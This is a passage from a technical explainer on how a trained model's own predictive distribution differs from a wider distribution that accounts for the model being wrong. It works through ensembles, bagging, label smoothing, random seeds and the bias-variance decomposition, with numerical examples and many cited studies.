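# A model's own predictive distribution and the wider distribution that allows for the model being wrong

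## Two distributions over the same answers

A predictive distribution assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question. For example, a weather forecast might give a 70% chance of rain and a 30% chance of dry weather. An image classifier assigns percentages to its labels, and a translation system ranks candidate sentences by probability. Researchers work with whole distributions because a single best guess doesn't show how close the second-best answer came.

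The probabilities come from a model, which can be wrong. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reproduces a photograph that the neural network EfficientNet mistakenly labelled "typewriter keyboard", with a probability of 83%. The network computed that figure from the picture, and it doesn't account for flaws in the network. A person who knew how such networks fail might reasonably choose a lower probability, so the same list of labels can have two sets of probabilities. Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning researcher at New York University and Genentech, writes p_f(y|x) for the distribution that a trained model f computes over answers y to an input x, and p(y|x) for a wider distribution that also includes uncertainty that f cannot represent.

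### From scores to probabilities

A classifier usually starts with scores. For each possible answer it computes a number s(y), which can be any size and is higher for answers that fit the input better. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_f(y|x) = exp(s(y)) / Σ exp(s(y′)), with the sum running over every possible answer y′.

Suppose four answers A, B, C and D have scores of 4.50, 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Their exponentials are about 90, 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 100, so the probabilities are 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01.

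Other formulas would also give non-negative numbers that add up to one. In the lecture notes *Machine Learning*, Cho (2025) derives softmax by also requiring the probabilities to maximize the average score plus the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Without the entropy term, all the probability would go to the highest-scoring answer. Cho justifies including entropy as a way for the modeller to admit that some things about the world remain unknown.

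That concession is general, and it does not make the resulting numbers accurate. Doubling all four scores keeps their ranking the same but raises A's probability from 0.90 to above 0.99. The classifier still picks A, so both versions get the same number of answers right.

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the correct answer, and lower is better. A forecast that put 0.90 on the correct answer scores 0.11, and one that put 0.06 on it scores 2.81. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) credits the rule to a 1952 proposal by the statistician I. J. Good. Its main attraction is that it rewards honest forecasts, a property that *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) defines precisely. If an event happens with probability 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has the lowest expected score, 0.61. A forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.76, and a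 forecast of 0.5 has 0.69. Both miss by 0.2, but the overconfident one scores worse. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* proves that, for forecasts of two outcomes, the log score generally penalises overconfidence more than an equal amount of underconfidence.

Training a classifier typically means adjusting its parameters to minimize the average log score on the training examples. The search is limited to a model class, which is the set of distributions that a given kind of model can produce under some setting of its parameters. For example, the class for a model with only a slope and an intercept is all straight lines. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) uses this example to show that if the true relationship is a curve, no amount of data will make the line fit it. A class that does not contain the true distribution is misspecified.

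Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that standard training recovers a single mapping from inputs to probabilities, "with no room for quantification of uncertainty about its correctness". The mapping can express doubt about the answer by giving B and C some probability, but it can't express doubt about whether the mapping itself is correct.

One common check on such a model is calibration. Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In an example from Baan and colleagues, 90 of 100 predictions made with probability 0.9 should be correct. The check applies to groups of cases, so it can show only a limited amount about any one of them. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster who forecasts a 70% chance of rain every morning is calibrated but never distinguishes a wet day from a dry one.

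### Cho's distinction

Cho came to the subject from protein design. *How to think of uncertainty and calibration …* describes a team that proposes new proteins by computer and tests them in a laboratory. The team has to balance designs that already look good against designs it knows little about, and a measure of uncertainty would let it adjust that balance. Cho also mentions machine translation, where a sentence usually has several equally good translations and a system that returns only one discards the rest. In both settings he wants to know how many plausible answers there are and what they are.

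The choice of distribution matters to Cho because a low score from one model can be enough to leave an answer off a list of plausible answers drawn from p_f. His follow-up post, *How to think of uncertainty and calibration … (2)*, therefore separates the two distributions: p takes into account uncertainty that the model cannot capture, while p_f covers at most the uncertainty that it can. His wording is a little loose, since he introduces p, too, as a distribution "returned by a machine learning model", but the formulas that follow make the difference clear. Most of them average a prediction over something that could have been different, such as the training sample or the random choices made during training.

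Cho averages each answer's probability across models and ignores how much it varies between them. He reasons that he only wants answers with reasonably high probabilities, and that the highest of these probabilities tend to vary less because a probability cannot exceed one. He acknowledges that this tendency is not reliable and suggests that some combination of average and variance might be better.

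The true distribution, written p*(y|x), is distinct from both p_f and p. It gives the unknown frequency with which each answer is correct or occurs, given x. If a question has exactly one right answer, p* gives that answer a probability of one, however unsure everyone is. p* is spread over several answers when the input leaves out something that affects the answer.

The literature uses these symbols differently. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write p(y|x) for the ground truth and use extra symbols for the best model in the class and the trained model. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) also uses p(y|x) for the ground truth, as does the statistician Cosma Shalizi's online notebook *Predictive Distributions in Statistics* (2026). Cho writes p* for the ground truth in his first post and p_data in the second and in the lecture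 notes. A sentence such as "the model approximates p(y|x)" can thus mean that the model is close to the ground truth, or only that it is close to an average of other models.

### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Much of the literature instead sorts uncertainty into two kinds. Irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty remains however much anyone learns, while reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and would shrink with more of it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin flip with asking someone who speaks no Swahili whether "kichwa" means head or tail. That person may put the chances at 50–50 in both cases, but a dictionary would settle the meaning of the word.

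Whether an error counts as reducible depends on what one is allowed to change. Kirchhof and colleagues report that researchers disagree about the error left over when a straight line is fitted to a curve. Some call it irreducible, because no data will remove it while the model stays a line. Others call it reducible, because a more flexible model would remove it.

Whether more data reduces uncertainty also depends on the kind of data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a problem with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. Every training example has input 0, where each label is a fresh coin flip. At input 1 the label is always the same, and a hidden coin flip fixed it in advance. A million more examples at input 0 would leave the forecast for input 1 at 50–50, while a single example at input 1 would reveal the label. The uncertainty at input 1 is ignorance,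 yet more data of the kind already collected never reduces it. The 50–50 forecast is sensible but far from p*, which gives one of the two labels a probability of one at input 1.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues argue more generally that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty has a definite meaning only after someone has specified a loss function, a learning method and a policy for gathering data.

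Cho sees little point in separating the two kinds of uncertainty when judging a finished system's predictions. Training data are almost never sufficient, and nobody can tell how badly the model class fits, so in practice he cannot tell the two kinds apart and includes both in p. This is convenient for listing plausible answers, but less so for someone deciding whether to pay for more data, who needs to know what the data would change.

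### Three equally good models

Suppose that three trained models, f1, f2 and f3, have performed equally well on past data. On a new question with four possible answers they give the following probabilities:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| f2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| f3 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The numbers are invented, but the situation is common. Researchers call the set of models that perform about equally well a Rashomon set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as all the models in a class whose error on test data is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's error. Because this error is an average over many cases, two models can have the same error but make mistakes on different cases. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for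 the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a loan applicant whom one model rejects and another, equally accurate model would have approved.

To a user who has only f1, the chance that the answer is something other than A appears to be one in ten, but in the average it is four in ten. B looks fifteen times less likely than A, although an equally good model makes B twice as likely as A. C looks negligible, but its probability in the average is 0.13, about three quarters of which comes from f3. A user who discards every answer below 0.10 would keep only A from f1, but would keep A, B and C from the average. D ranks last in both distributions, since none of the three models gives it more than 0.04.

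The user could not recover any of this by studying f1 more closely, because f1 would have output the same four numbers even if f2 and f3 had matched them exactly.

Still, the average could be the worse forecast. If the correct answer is A, f1 has a log score of 0.11 and the average 0.51, so widening the distribution made the forecast worse. If the correct answer is B, the average does better, scoring 1.39 against f1's 2.81. Which of the two is closer to p* depends on the world, and we cannot determine it from the disagreement among three models. All three may also be wrong. If the answer is D, the average scores 3.91, which is better than f1's 4.61 but still very poor.

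### A distribution that someone has to build

The average in the table depends on the choice of these three models, their equal weights, and the decision to average probabilities. If an analyst has reason to distrust f2 and leaves it out, the average of f1 and f3 is (0.75, 0.075, 0.165, 0.01), and C overtakes B as the second most likely answer. If the analyst keeps all three models but averages their scores before applying softmax, the result is about (0.69, 0.19, 0.10, 0.02). Each of these is a wider distribution for the same f1 and the same question, and no measurement can determine which is correct.

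In the essay excerpted in *Why probability probably doesn't exist* (2025), the statistician David Spiegelhalter goes further. He says that practically any numerical probability is constructed from judgements and "(often doubtful) assumptions", and that in most circumstances it does not even estimate an underlying true quantity. On that view, p* is itself an idealisation for many one-off questions, though it remains useful where cases repeat and someone can count outcomes. The narrower point about p holds whether or not he is right. As Bickford Smith and colleagues argue for machine learning, a predictive distribution reflects assumptions and design decisions made with incomplete knowledge, and in general nothing guarantees that it will match reality.

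Statisticians have several established ways of making those decisions. The simplest is to estimate the parameters once, plug them in and use the resulting p_f. Shalizi observes that this ignores that the data could have come out differently. The Bayesian alternative starts from prior probabilities over parameter settings, updates them on the data and averages the predictions of all the settings, weighted by the updated probabilities. A third approach builds a distribution out of nested prediction sets, each designed to contain the answer with a chosen probability. Shalizi finds it "not at all obvious" that, with limited data, the extra spread of the Bayesian distribution gets anything right.

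Schweighofer and colleagues show how much measured uncertainty depends on such choices even after the models are fixed. They want to measure how far a prediction is from the true distribution p*, but p* is unknown, so an analyst has to choose a distribution to predict with and one to stand in for p*. Three options for each give nine different measures of uncertainty. With f1 as the prediction and the average as the stand-in, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the gap between two distributions, is 0.23. If the average fills both roles, the divergence is zero by construction, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about the question.

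They add that the Bayesian average need not approach the true distribution even when the analyst computes it perfectly, although it often works well in practice for flexible models such as neural networks. Shalizi gives two conditions under which it would do so as data accumulate: some setting of the parameters must reproduce the true distribution exactly, and the updating must converge on that setting.

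## Averaging over data, noise and training choices

Equally good models can disagree for many reasons, and Cho's second post goes through the ones he could think of. Training data are finite, and inputs and labels contain measurement errors. Training and the search for good settings both involve random choices. Some variables that affect the answer aren't among the model's inputs. For most of these, he averages over whatever could have been different, giving more weight to more likely cases. Nobody can compute this average exactly, because it requires data or models that don't exist. People compute an easier approximation instead, and their choice of approximation affects which uncertainty ends up in p(y|x).

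### Finite data

Write D for a training set of N examples and LEARN for the whole procedure that turns D into a model. LEARN(D)(x) is then the distribution that the resulting model gives for input x. For the one training set that a team actually has, it is p_f(y|x). Another N examples from the same population would have produced a somewhat different model, and Cho averages over all such draws:

p(y|x) = E_D[LEARN(D)(x)], where D is N independent draws from the data distribution.

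Computing this would take many fresh training sets, and a team that had them would do better to merge them into one large set. Researchers usually use the bootstrap instead. They draw one of their N examples at random, put it back, and repeat until they have N draws. Some examples appear two or three times and others not at all. The researchers then train a model on this resample, do the same with further resamples, and average the predictions. The whole procedure is called bagging.

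The chance that one draw in a resample misses a given example is 1 − 1/N, so the chance that all N draws miss it is (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as N grows. A resample therefore contains about 63% of the distinct examples on average. Two independent resamples share about 40% of the original examples, since 0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.40.

For example, a training set might contain ten examples with the same input x, seven labelled A and three labelled B. One learning rule outputs the label frequencies, so p_f(A|x) = 0.7. Across resamples, the frequency of A has a standard deviation of about 0.14 but a mean of 0.7, so bagging leaves the forecast unchanged, even though ten examples are weak evidence for 0.7. That uncertainty appears only in the variance, which Cho chose to ignore. A second rule puts all its probability on the more common label, so p_f(A|x) = 1. B is more common in some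 resamples, so the average for A falls to 0.90 (splitting ties evenly). Averaging widens this forecast because the second rule turns small changes in the data into large changes in probability.

With B resamples, a team must train and store B models and run all of them on every question. Cho considers this often infeasible in deep learning, where a single training run already needs a huge dataset. Resampling the test examples takes much less compute because it needs no retraining, but it measures the uncertainty in one model's accuracy, not in any particular answer.

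Neural networks raise a second difficulty. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, found that bagging gave worse results than training every network on the full dataset. An experiment in *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) suggests that the cause is the data each resample leaves out. Networks trained on 31,500 distinct CIFAR-10 images, about 63% of the total, lost roughly as much accuracy as networks trained on resamples, so the duplicates mattered little. The bootstrap average therefore differs systematically from Cho's formula, because every model in it trained on less distinct data than f did.

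### Noisy inputs

Suppose that x is a reading from an instrument and z is the clean value behind it. The noise process C(x|z) gives the probability of reading x when the clean value is z. If f works well on clean inputs, the wider distribution averages its predictions over the clean values that could have produced the reading:

p(y|x) = Σ P(z|x) p_f(y|z), with the sum running over every possible z.

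This needs no retraining. One draws several plausible values of z, runs f on each and averages the results, so the cost is a few extra predictions. The hard part is P(z|x), which goes backwards from the reading to its cause. Bayes' rule gives

P(z|x) = C(x|z) π(z) / Σ C(x|z′) π(z′),

where π(z) is how common the clean value z is before anyone takes a reading.

Cho's version has no π. He assumes that the noise is symmetric, so that C(x|z) = C(z|x), and draws the clean values from C(z|x), which adds more noise to the reading instead of removing it. Under this assumption, Bayes' rule gives P(z|x) = C(z|x) only if all the clean inputs z that could have produced the reading were equally likely beforehand, because π(z) cancels only when it is the same for all of them.

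The omission can matter a great deal. For example, a sensor might report whether a valve is open or closed and be wrong 10% of the time in both directions. The model gives a leak a probability of 0.90 if the valve is open and 0.10 if it is closed. If the sensor reads "open", taking the reading at face value gives a leak probability of 0.90, and Cho's shortcut gives 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.82. But if the valve is open only 5% of the time, most "open" readings are wrong. The probability that the valve is open is then 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 0.32, and the probability of a leak is about 0.36. The shortcut is much safer for something like a thermometer accurate to a tenth of a degree, since 20.0 and 20.1 degrees are about equally common.

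In practice C is usually unknown too, so engineers invent corruptions that seem realistic, such as shifting or cropping a photograph, and train on the corrupted copies. This is called data augmentation. SSMBA, a method from Cho and his collaborators, learns a corruption process for text from unlabelled sentences. Augmentation makes training longer but produces a single model that needs only one prediction per question. With either approach, a model whose training inputs were themselves noisy readings has already fitted the relationship between readings and answers, so averaging its predictions over possible clean values counts the noise twice.

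### Noisy labels

Cho assumes that the recorded label is the clean one with probability α. Otherwise, it is drawn uniformly from all L labels, including the clean one.

If we again assume that all labels are equally common beforehand, the recorded label is the clean one with probability α + (1 − α)/L, because a random replacement sometimes picks the right label. Each other label is the clean one with probability (1 − α)/L. With α = 0.9 and four labels, the recorded label gets 0.925 and each of the others gets 0.025.

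Label smoothing trains the model on these weights instead of on the recorded label alone, so the loss for one example is the weighted average of the log scores for all L labels. Since the average log score is best when the predicted probabilities match the weights, a model that fits the example perfectly gives the recorded label 0.925. Ordinary training would keep pushing that probability towards one, and the gap between the labels' scores would grow without limit. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) proposed the method and described it as random replacement of labels. With 1,000 image classes and a 10% chance of replacement, smoothing cut the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) points out that flipping labels at random during training produces the same label distribution on average. Smoothing computes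 that average directly, with almost no extra computation.

Cho's post mistakenly gives the recorded label a weight of 1 − (1 − α)/L, which is 0.975 in the example and makes the weights add up to 1.05. If there is any noise, this weight is correct only when L = 2. The practical effect is small, because rescaling the weights to add up to one gives the recorded label 0.929 instead of the correct 0.925.

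His argument for smoothing is also loose. He wants to reduce the variance of log p_f across the labels that might be the clean one, and observes that raising all these logarithms towards their maximum of zero does so indirectly. But low variance is a poor goal on its own, because an uninformative model that gives every label the same probability has zero variance. Explaining smoothing through random replacement avoids this problem.

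Smoothing changes p_f itself, whereas the other averages build a second distribution on top of it. When labels really are noisy, smoothing can move predictions further from the truth. Suppose many training examples share an input and 10% of their labels are random replacements. Ordinary training would give the clean label its observed frequency, 0.925. Smoothing would lower this to about 0.86, even though the clean label is certain. The derivation makes more sense when each input appears only once and a network could memorise its label. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) reports promising results for smoothing on noisy labels but little theory to explain them, beyond the idea that it is "conservative".

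Uniform replacement is also a strong assumption, since people mistake a husky for a wolf far more often than for a teapot. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) describes an alternative, label relaxation, that limits the total probability of the other labels. Any forecast within the limit has zero loss, so the modeller doesn't have to decide how to divide that probability among the other labels.

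### Random training choices

Training the same network twice on the same data usually gives two different models. The program draws random numbers to set the starting parameters, to order the examples and group them into batches, and to switch off parts of the network temporarily, a technique called dropout. Parallel hardware can add variation of its own. Cho gathers all of this into a variable ε and makes it a second input to the learning procedure, much as *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* treats the random seed:

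p(y|x) = E_ε[LEARN(D, ε)(x)].

Unlike fresh training sets, fresh values of ε are free, so anyone with enough computing time can approximate this average as closely as they like. The stand-in is an ensemble of M models that differ only in their seeds:

p(y|x) ≈ (1/M) Σ p_fm(y|x), with the sum running over the models f1 to fM.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues popularised this method for neural networks, with five members as the default. Training compute, storage and prediction compute all grow in proportion to M, as *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) notes, and using more than ten members improves results little.

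If a team has trained ten models and wants to find several plausible answers with sensible probabilities, Cho argues that it is better to average all ten than to keep only the one with the best accuracy on the validation set, the examples held back for such choices. He gives this as the reason one "should not tune a random seed". In the earlier example, choosing f1 over two equally good models would have removed B and C from the list of plausible answers.

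A small lead on the validation set is also weak evidence that one run is better. If exactly one of two runs is right on 5% of 1,000 validation examples, chance alone typically produces an accuracy gap of about 0.7 points. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on 13 tasks and found that no seed was consistently better, not even the popular choice of 42.

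Running many models for every question takes a lot of compute, so Cho points to distillation, in which a new model trains on the ensemble's averaged distribution instead of the original labels. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tried this with small language models. Distilling eight models into one of 300 million parameters kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. They averaged scores rather than probabilities, so their combined distribution isn't quite Cho's. Still, the result shows that a single model can be trained so that its own distribution, p_f(y|x), approximates the p(y|x) of a set of models.

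Kim and colleagues also found that changing only the starting parameters, or only the order of the data, gave most of the benefit of changing both. The gain may depend on model size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the distributions over the next word or word fragment from language models trained with different seeds. Late in training, these distributions became more similar again for the larger models but not for the smaller ones. They converged sooner for frequent words than for rare ones.

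### Hyperparameter search

Someone also has to choose the settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the learning rate and the size of the network. These are the hyperparameters. The normal method is to try many combinations and keep the one that does best on the validation set. Cho identifies two accidents in this process: which combinations the search happened to try, and which examples happened to be in the validation set. He gives no formula, but one follows from the model of the whole pipeline that Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) set out in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. If V is the validation set, ξ the random choices in the search and λ(V, ξ) the settings it selects, then

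p(y|x) = E_V,ξ[LEARN(D, λ(V, ξ))(x)].

Properly estimating the variance caused by hyperparameter choice requires repeating the entire search. Bouthillier and colleagues ran 20 independent searches of up to 200 trials each for every search method they studied, or up to 4,000 training runs for one method on one task. On average, the choice of hyperparameters caused about as much variance in measured performance as the starting parameters did. A team that averages over seeds but tunes only once therefore omits a source of variance about as large as the starting parameters.

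A stand-in that takes much less computation is to reuse the models that the search has already trained. In *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020) combined models from a random search with several seeds for each setting, and this did better on image classification than varying the seeds alone. *OmicsGBench* (2026), a benchmark for neural networks on molecular-biology data, averages the ten settings with the best validation results. For graph neural networks, the test results of these ten varied widely, which suggests that the top-ranked setting may rank first only because the validation set is small. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that, in general, no theory guarantees that the best setting on one set of examples is the best on another.

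Averaging the top ten models requires almost no extra training, but each question then needs ten predictions. All ten come from one search and one validation set, so they don't show which models would have scored best on another validation set. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) mentions the further drawback that models taken straight from a search have not trained on the validation examples, whereas the usual workflow retrains on all the data after tuning. Tuning a single configuration remains the common practice.

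Cho calls the randomness of the search one of his favourite kinds of uncertainty, because it would vanish if computing power were unlimited. Others would therefore classify it as reducible, but he doubts that it is, since nobody will ever have that much computing power.

All these retraining averages reflect only what the builder varied, as *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) states for ensembles. A flaw that affects every training run in the same way remains in the average.

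### Unobserved variables

The last item on Cho's list would remain even with perfect training. Suppose the answer y depends on the input x and on something else, u, so that y = g(x, u). Knowing both x and u determines the single correct answer, but knowing only x leaves several possible answers.

Take the English question "Are you coming?" and its French translation. If the speaker is talking to a friend, the translation is "Tu viens ?". If the speaker is talking to a stranger or to a group, it is "Vous venez ?". Here u is the person or people addressed. Say that 60% of the time it is a friend, 30% a stranger and 10% a group. The true distribution adds up the probabilities of all values of u that lead to the same answer:

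p*(y|x) = Σ P(u|x) · 1[g(x, u) = y], where the last factor is 1 if u leads to y and 0 otherwise.

This gives 0.6 for "Tu viens ?" and 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 for "Vous venez ?". Both are correct translations, and more examples of the same kind would only confirm the split. No forecast based on x alone can have an expected log score below 0.67, but a translator who could see the speaker would score zero.

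Averaging over retrained models does not help here. If p_f already gives 0.6 and 0.4, good retrained models will give the same numbers. The model class needs to be able to represent several answers at once, as a softmax over whole sentences can. A model that chose the pronoun and the verb independently, each with the right frequencies, would produce a mismatch such as "Tu venez" 48% of the time. For answers with many parts, Cho suggests networks with random hidden variables, where one draw serves as u by setting the direction for the whole answer.

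This flexibility can lead to overfitting, because a model that can represent several correct answers can also represent recording errors. If the training data contain "Vous venez ?" where f gives "Tu viens ?", we can't tell from the label alone whether someone made a mistake or spoke to a stranger. Label smoothing would treat it as noise and give the same small weight to every other sentence, including nonsense. We also can't ensure that the model's hidden variable corresponds to u when people may not know what u is or whether it exists.

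### Same accuracy, different answers

How much difference these averages make in practice depends on how much individual predictions vary from one trained model to the next. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this variation, because the models in a Rashomon set are about equally accurate but can still disagree on individual cases. Researchers who worry about arbitrary decisions call this disagreement predictive multiplicity, and *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) explains that in industry it is called churn.

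Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured it on nine chemistry datasets with between 304 and 4,658 training examples. For each dataset they drew ten bootstrap resamples, trained a small neural network on each, and compared all 45 pairs of networks on the same test examples. Depending on the dataset, two networks differed in accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points and predicted different classes for 8.0% to 21.8% of the test examples. On the BACE dataset, accuracy differed by 1.8 points, while the predicted class changed for about one molecule in six. A laboratory that used the predictions to choose what to synthesise would get a noticeably different list after retraining.

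The bootstrap only approximates drawing fresh data. Resamples could exaggerate the instability, because they contain fewer distinct examples, or understate it, because they overlap.

In the same experiments, the effect of averaging depended on what varied between the networks. Bagging five networks cut the share of changed predictions by 40% to 54% on all nine datasets. Averaging five networks trained on the same resample with different seeds changed that share by less than one percentage point on eight of them, which makes sense because all five share the accidents of one data sample. Prastalo and Jablonka report that bagging did not reduce accuracy, but their single networks and seed ensembles also trained on resamples, so every method in the comparison was trained without a third of the distinct examples. Their result therefore need not contradict the earlier finding that bagging harms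 neural networks.

Retraining the network just once lets a chemist see which predictions differ most between the two networks. In tests, reviewing the 30% of predictions with the largest differences caught between 48% and 83% of the class changes found by comparing all ten networks.

Seeds alone can have a similar but smaller effect. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Zhou and colleagues' five RoBERTa models had an average accuracy of 85.05%, with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points. Yet pairs of these models disagreed on 5.2% of the questions on average. Exactly one model is right in each disagreement, so each model in a pair must typically have been right on roughly half of them.

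Even showing that two averages are equal takes more runs than researchers usually make. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) analyse a case where two runs per training method gave about a 3% chance of confirming that the methods performed equally well within a small margin. Reaching an 80% chance would have taken twelve runs per method, even if the methods had been exactly equal.

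For a language model, the wording of a question acts somewhat like input noise, since many sentences can express the same request. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models answer paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics, with random sampling switched off. The paraphrases passed automatic checks for equivalence, and human annotators judged 92% to 98% of those they reviewed to be equivalent. Accuracy typically moved by no more than five points, but for up to 23% of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all wordings. With GPT-4.1 on the factual benchmark SimpleQA, accuracy was 38.3% for the original wording and 38.4% by majority vote, yet 13.9% of the grades differed. Some of those differences were between a wrong answer and no answer, which the graders counted separately. The models date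 from 2025 or earlier, and in the one family tested at several sizes, the larger models were more consistent.

Taking a majority vote over the wordings lowered accuracy more often than it raised it. The paraphrases may be more useful to a user who wants a list of plausible answers, because in some cases a further 30% of questions received a correct answer under at least one wording. Part of that gain arises because a longer list is more likely to contain the right answer, and the user still has to work out which one it is.

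## What retraining does not reveal

A mistake that every retrained model makes stays in p(y|x), and it can be large even when the models hardly disagree.

### Noise, bias and variance

Statisticians split a model's expected error into three parts, and retraining can measure only one of them. The split is simplest when the answer is a number. Let m(x) be the mean of the true distribution p*(y|x) and s²(x) its variance. Let f(x) be the prediction of one trained model, and f̄(x) the average prediction over all the datasets and random training choices that could have occurred. The expected squared error is then

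E[(y − f(x))²] = s²(x) + (m(x) − f̄(x))² + E[(f(x) − f̄(x))²].

The first term is the noise, which remains even if the prediction is exactly m(x). The second is the squared bias, where the bias is the gap between the average model and the truth. The third is the variance, the scatter of individual models around their average. The formula comes from writing the error as (y − m) + (m − f̄) + (f̄ − f), squaring it and averaging. The cross terms vanish because the noise in a new observation is independent of the training run and the models' deviations from f̄ average to zero.

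The variance involves only predictions, so anyone with enough computing time and data can estimate it. The bias also involves m(x), which nobody knows.

Suppose trips on a taxi route take 10 minutes on average, with a noise variance of 1, and five networks all predict 12 minutes. The variance between them is zero and the squared bias is 4, so the expected squared error is 5. The table compares these networks with two other invented ensembles.

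| Five predictions (minutes) | Average | Variance between networks | Squared gap between average and truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| 11, 11.5, 12, 12.5, 13 | 12 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The second ensemble's average is 2 minutes out, which cannot be inferred from its standard deviation of 0.7 minutes. The third ensemble's members disagree most, but their average is the most accurate. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati, 2026) restates an exact rule that covers all three rows. The squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance between them. Averaging therefore removes no error if every member is off by the same amount, because the variance is then zero.

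*Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026), a study of river-flow forecasts, writes each ensemble member's error as a common part b(x) plus a part specific to that member. Subtracting one member's prediction from another's cancels b(x), so no comparison between members can detect it. The common part can be large. *Wrong Together* (2026) puts it at 58% of the error variance for language models that simulate human users.

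### The same split for probabilities

When the prediction is a distribution over answers, the log score takes the place of the squared error. The expected log score of a randomly trained model is

H(p*) + KL(p*, c) + E[KL(c, p_f)],

where H is the entropy and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The terms are again noise, bias and variance. The distribution c is the central prediction, which plays the role of f̄. As *A Bias-Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets* (2024) explains, the central prediction for squared error is the ordinary average, but for the log score it comes from averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. The result then has to be rescaled to add up to one.

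If training is equally likely to produce any of the three equally good models f1, f2 and f3 from the first section, their central prediction is the average of scores given there, about (0.69, 0.19, 0.10, 0.02). The variance term, which measures their disagreement, is 0.235. If A is the only correct answer, the noise is zero, the bias is 0.372 and the models' average log score is 0.607. If D is the only correct answer, the bias is 3.908 and the average log score is 4.143. The disagreement is the same in both cases, although the bias is about ten times as large in the second.

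Cho averages the probabilities themselves, so his p(y|x) differs from the central prediction. Its log score is worse if A is correct (0.51 instead of 0.37), better if B is correct (1.39 instead of 1.68), and almost the same if D is correct.

### Variance from data and from training

The variance has two sources of its own. With D for the training set and ε for the random training choices, as before,

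Var(f) = E_D[Var_ε(f)] + Var_D(E_ε[f]).

The first part, the procedural part, is the scatter between networks that differ only in their random choices, averaged over datasets. The second, the data part, is how much the typical network would change if the dataset were different. The members of a seed ensemble all train on one dataset, so their disagreement can reflect only the procedural part.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, measured how much this matters. They needed a problem with a known p*, so they generated data from

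y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise, with noise variance x⁴ and x between 0 and 1.

Below x = 0.4 the curve goes through more than seven full waves with hardly any noise (the standard deviation is 0.01 at x = 0.1). Above 0.4 the curve slopes gently, and the standard deviation of the noise grows to 1. The inputs are drawn mostly from higher values, with only about 18% below 0.4. A network with 100 training points therefore has about 18 from which to reconstruct more than seven waves.

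Each network had four hidden layers of 100 units and two outputs, a mean and a noise variance. The ensemble had ten such networks with different starting parameters. In the usual reading, the variance between their means is the epistemic uncertainty, and the average of their noise variances is the aleatoric uncertainty.

For comparison, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 fresh datasets and trained networks from ten initialisations on each. They call the spread of the resulting 200 networks the reference distribution. In building it, they actually carried out the averages over D and ε that Cho wrote down, which was possible because they could draw as much new data as they needed.

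The ensemble's variance was much too small. With 100 training points, it averaged 0.007 over the test inputs, compared with 0.041 for the reference distribution. With 500 points, the averages were 0.004 and 0.013. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the missing data part, because removing that part from the reference distribution brought it much closer to the ensemble.

This explanation seems incomplete. They also found that the procedural part was larger at almost every input, which suggests it made up at least half of the total on average. The ensemble's variance was well below half of the total at both sample sizes, so the ensemble probably missed some of the procedural part too.

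### Bias that passes for noise

Second, the networks' predictions differed little on the left side of the curve, where they were most wrong, because all the networks smoothed over the waves in much the same way. But their estimates of the noise were far too high.

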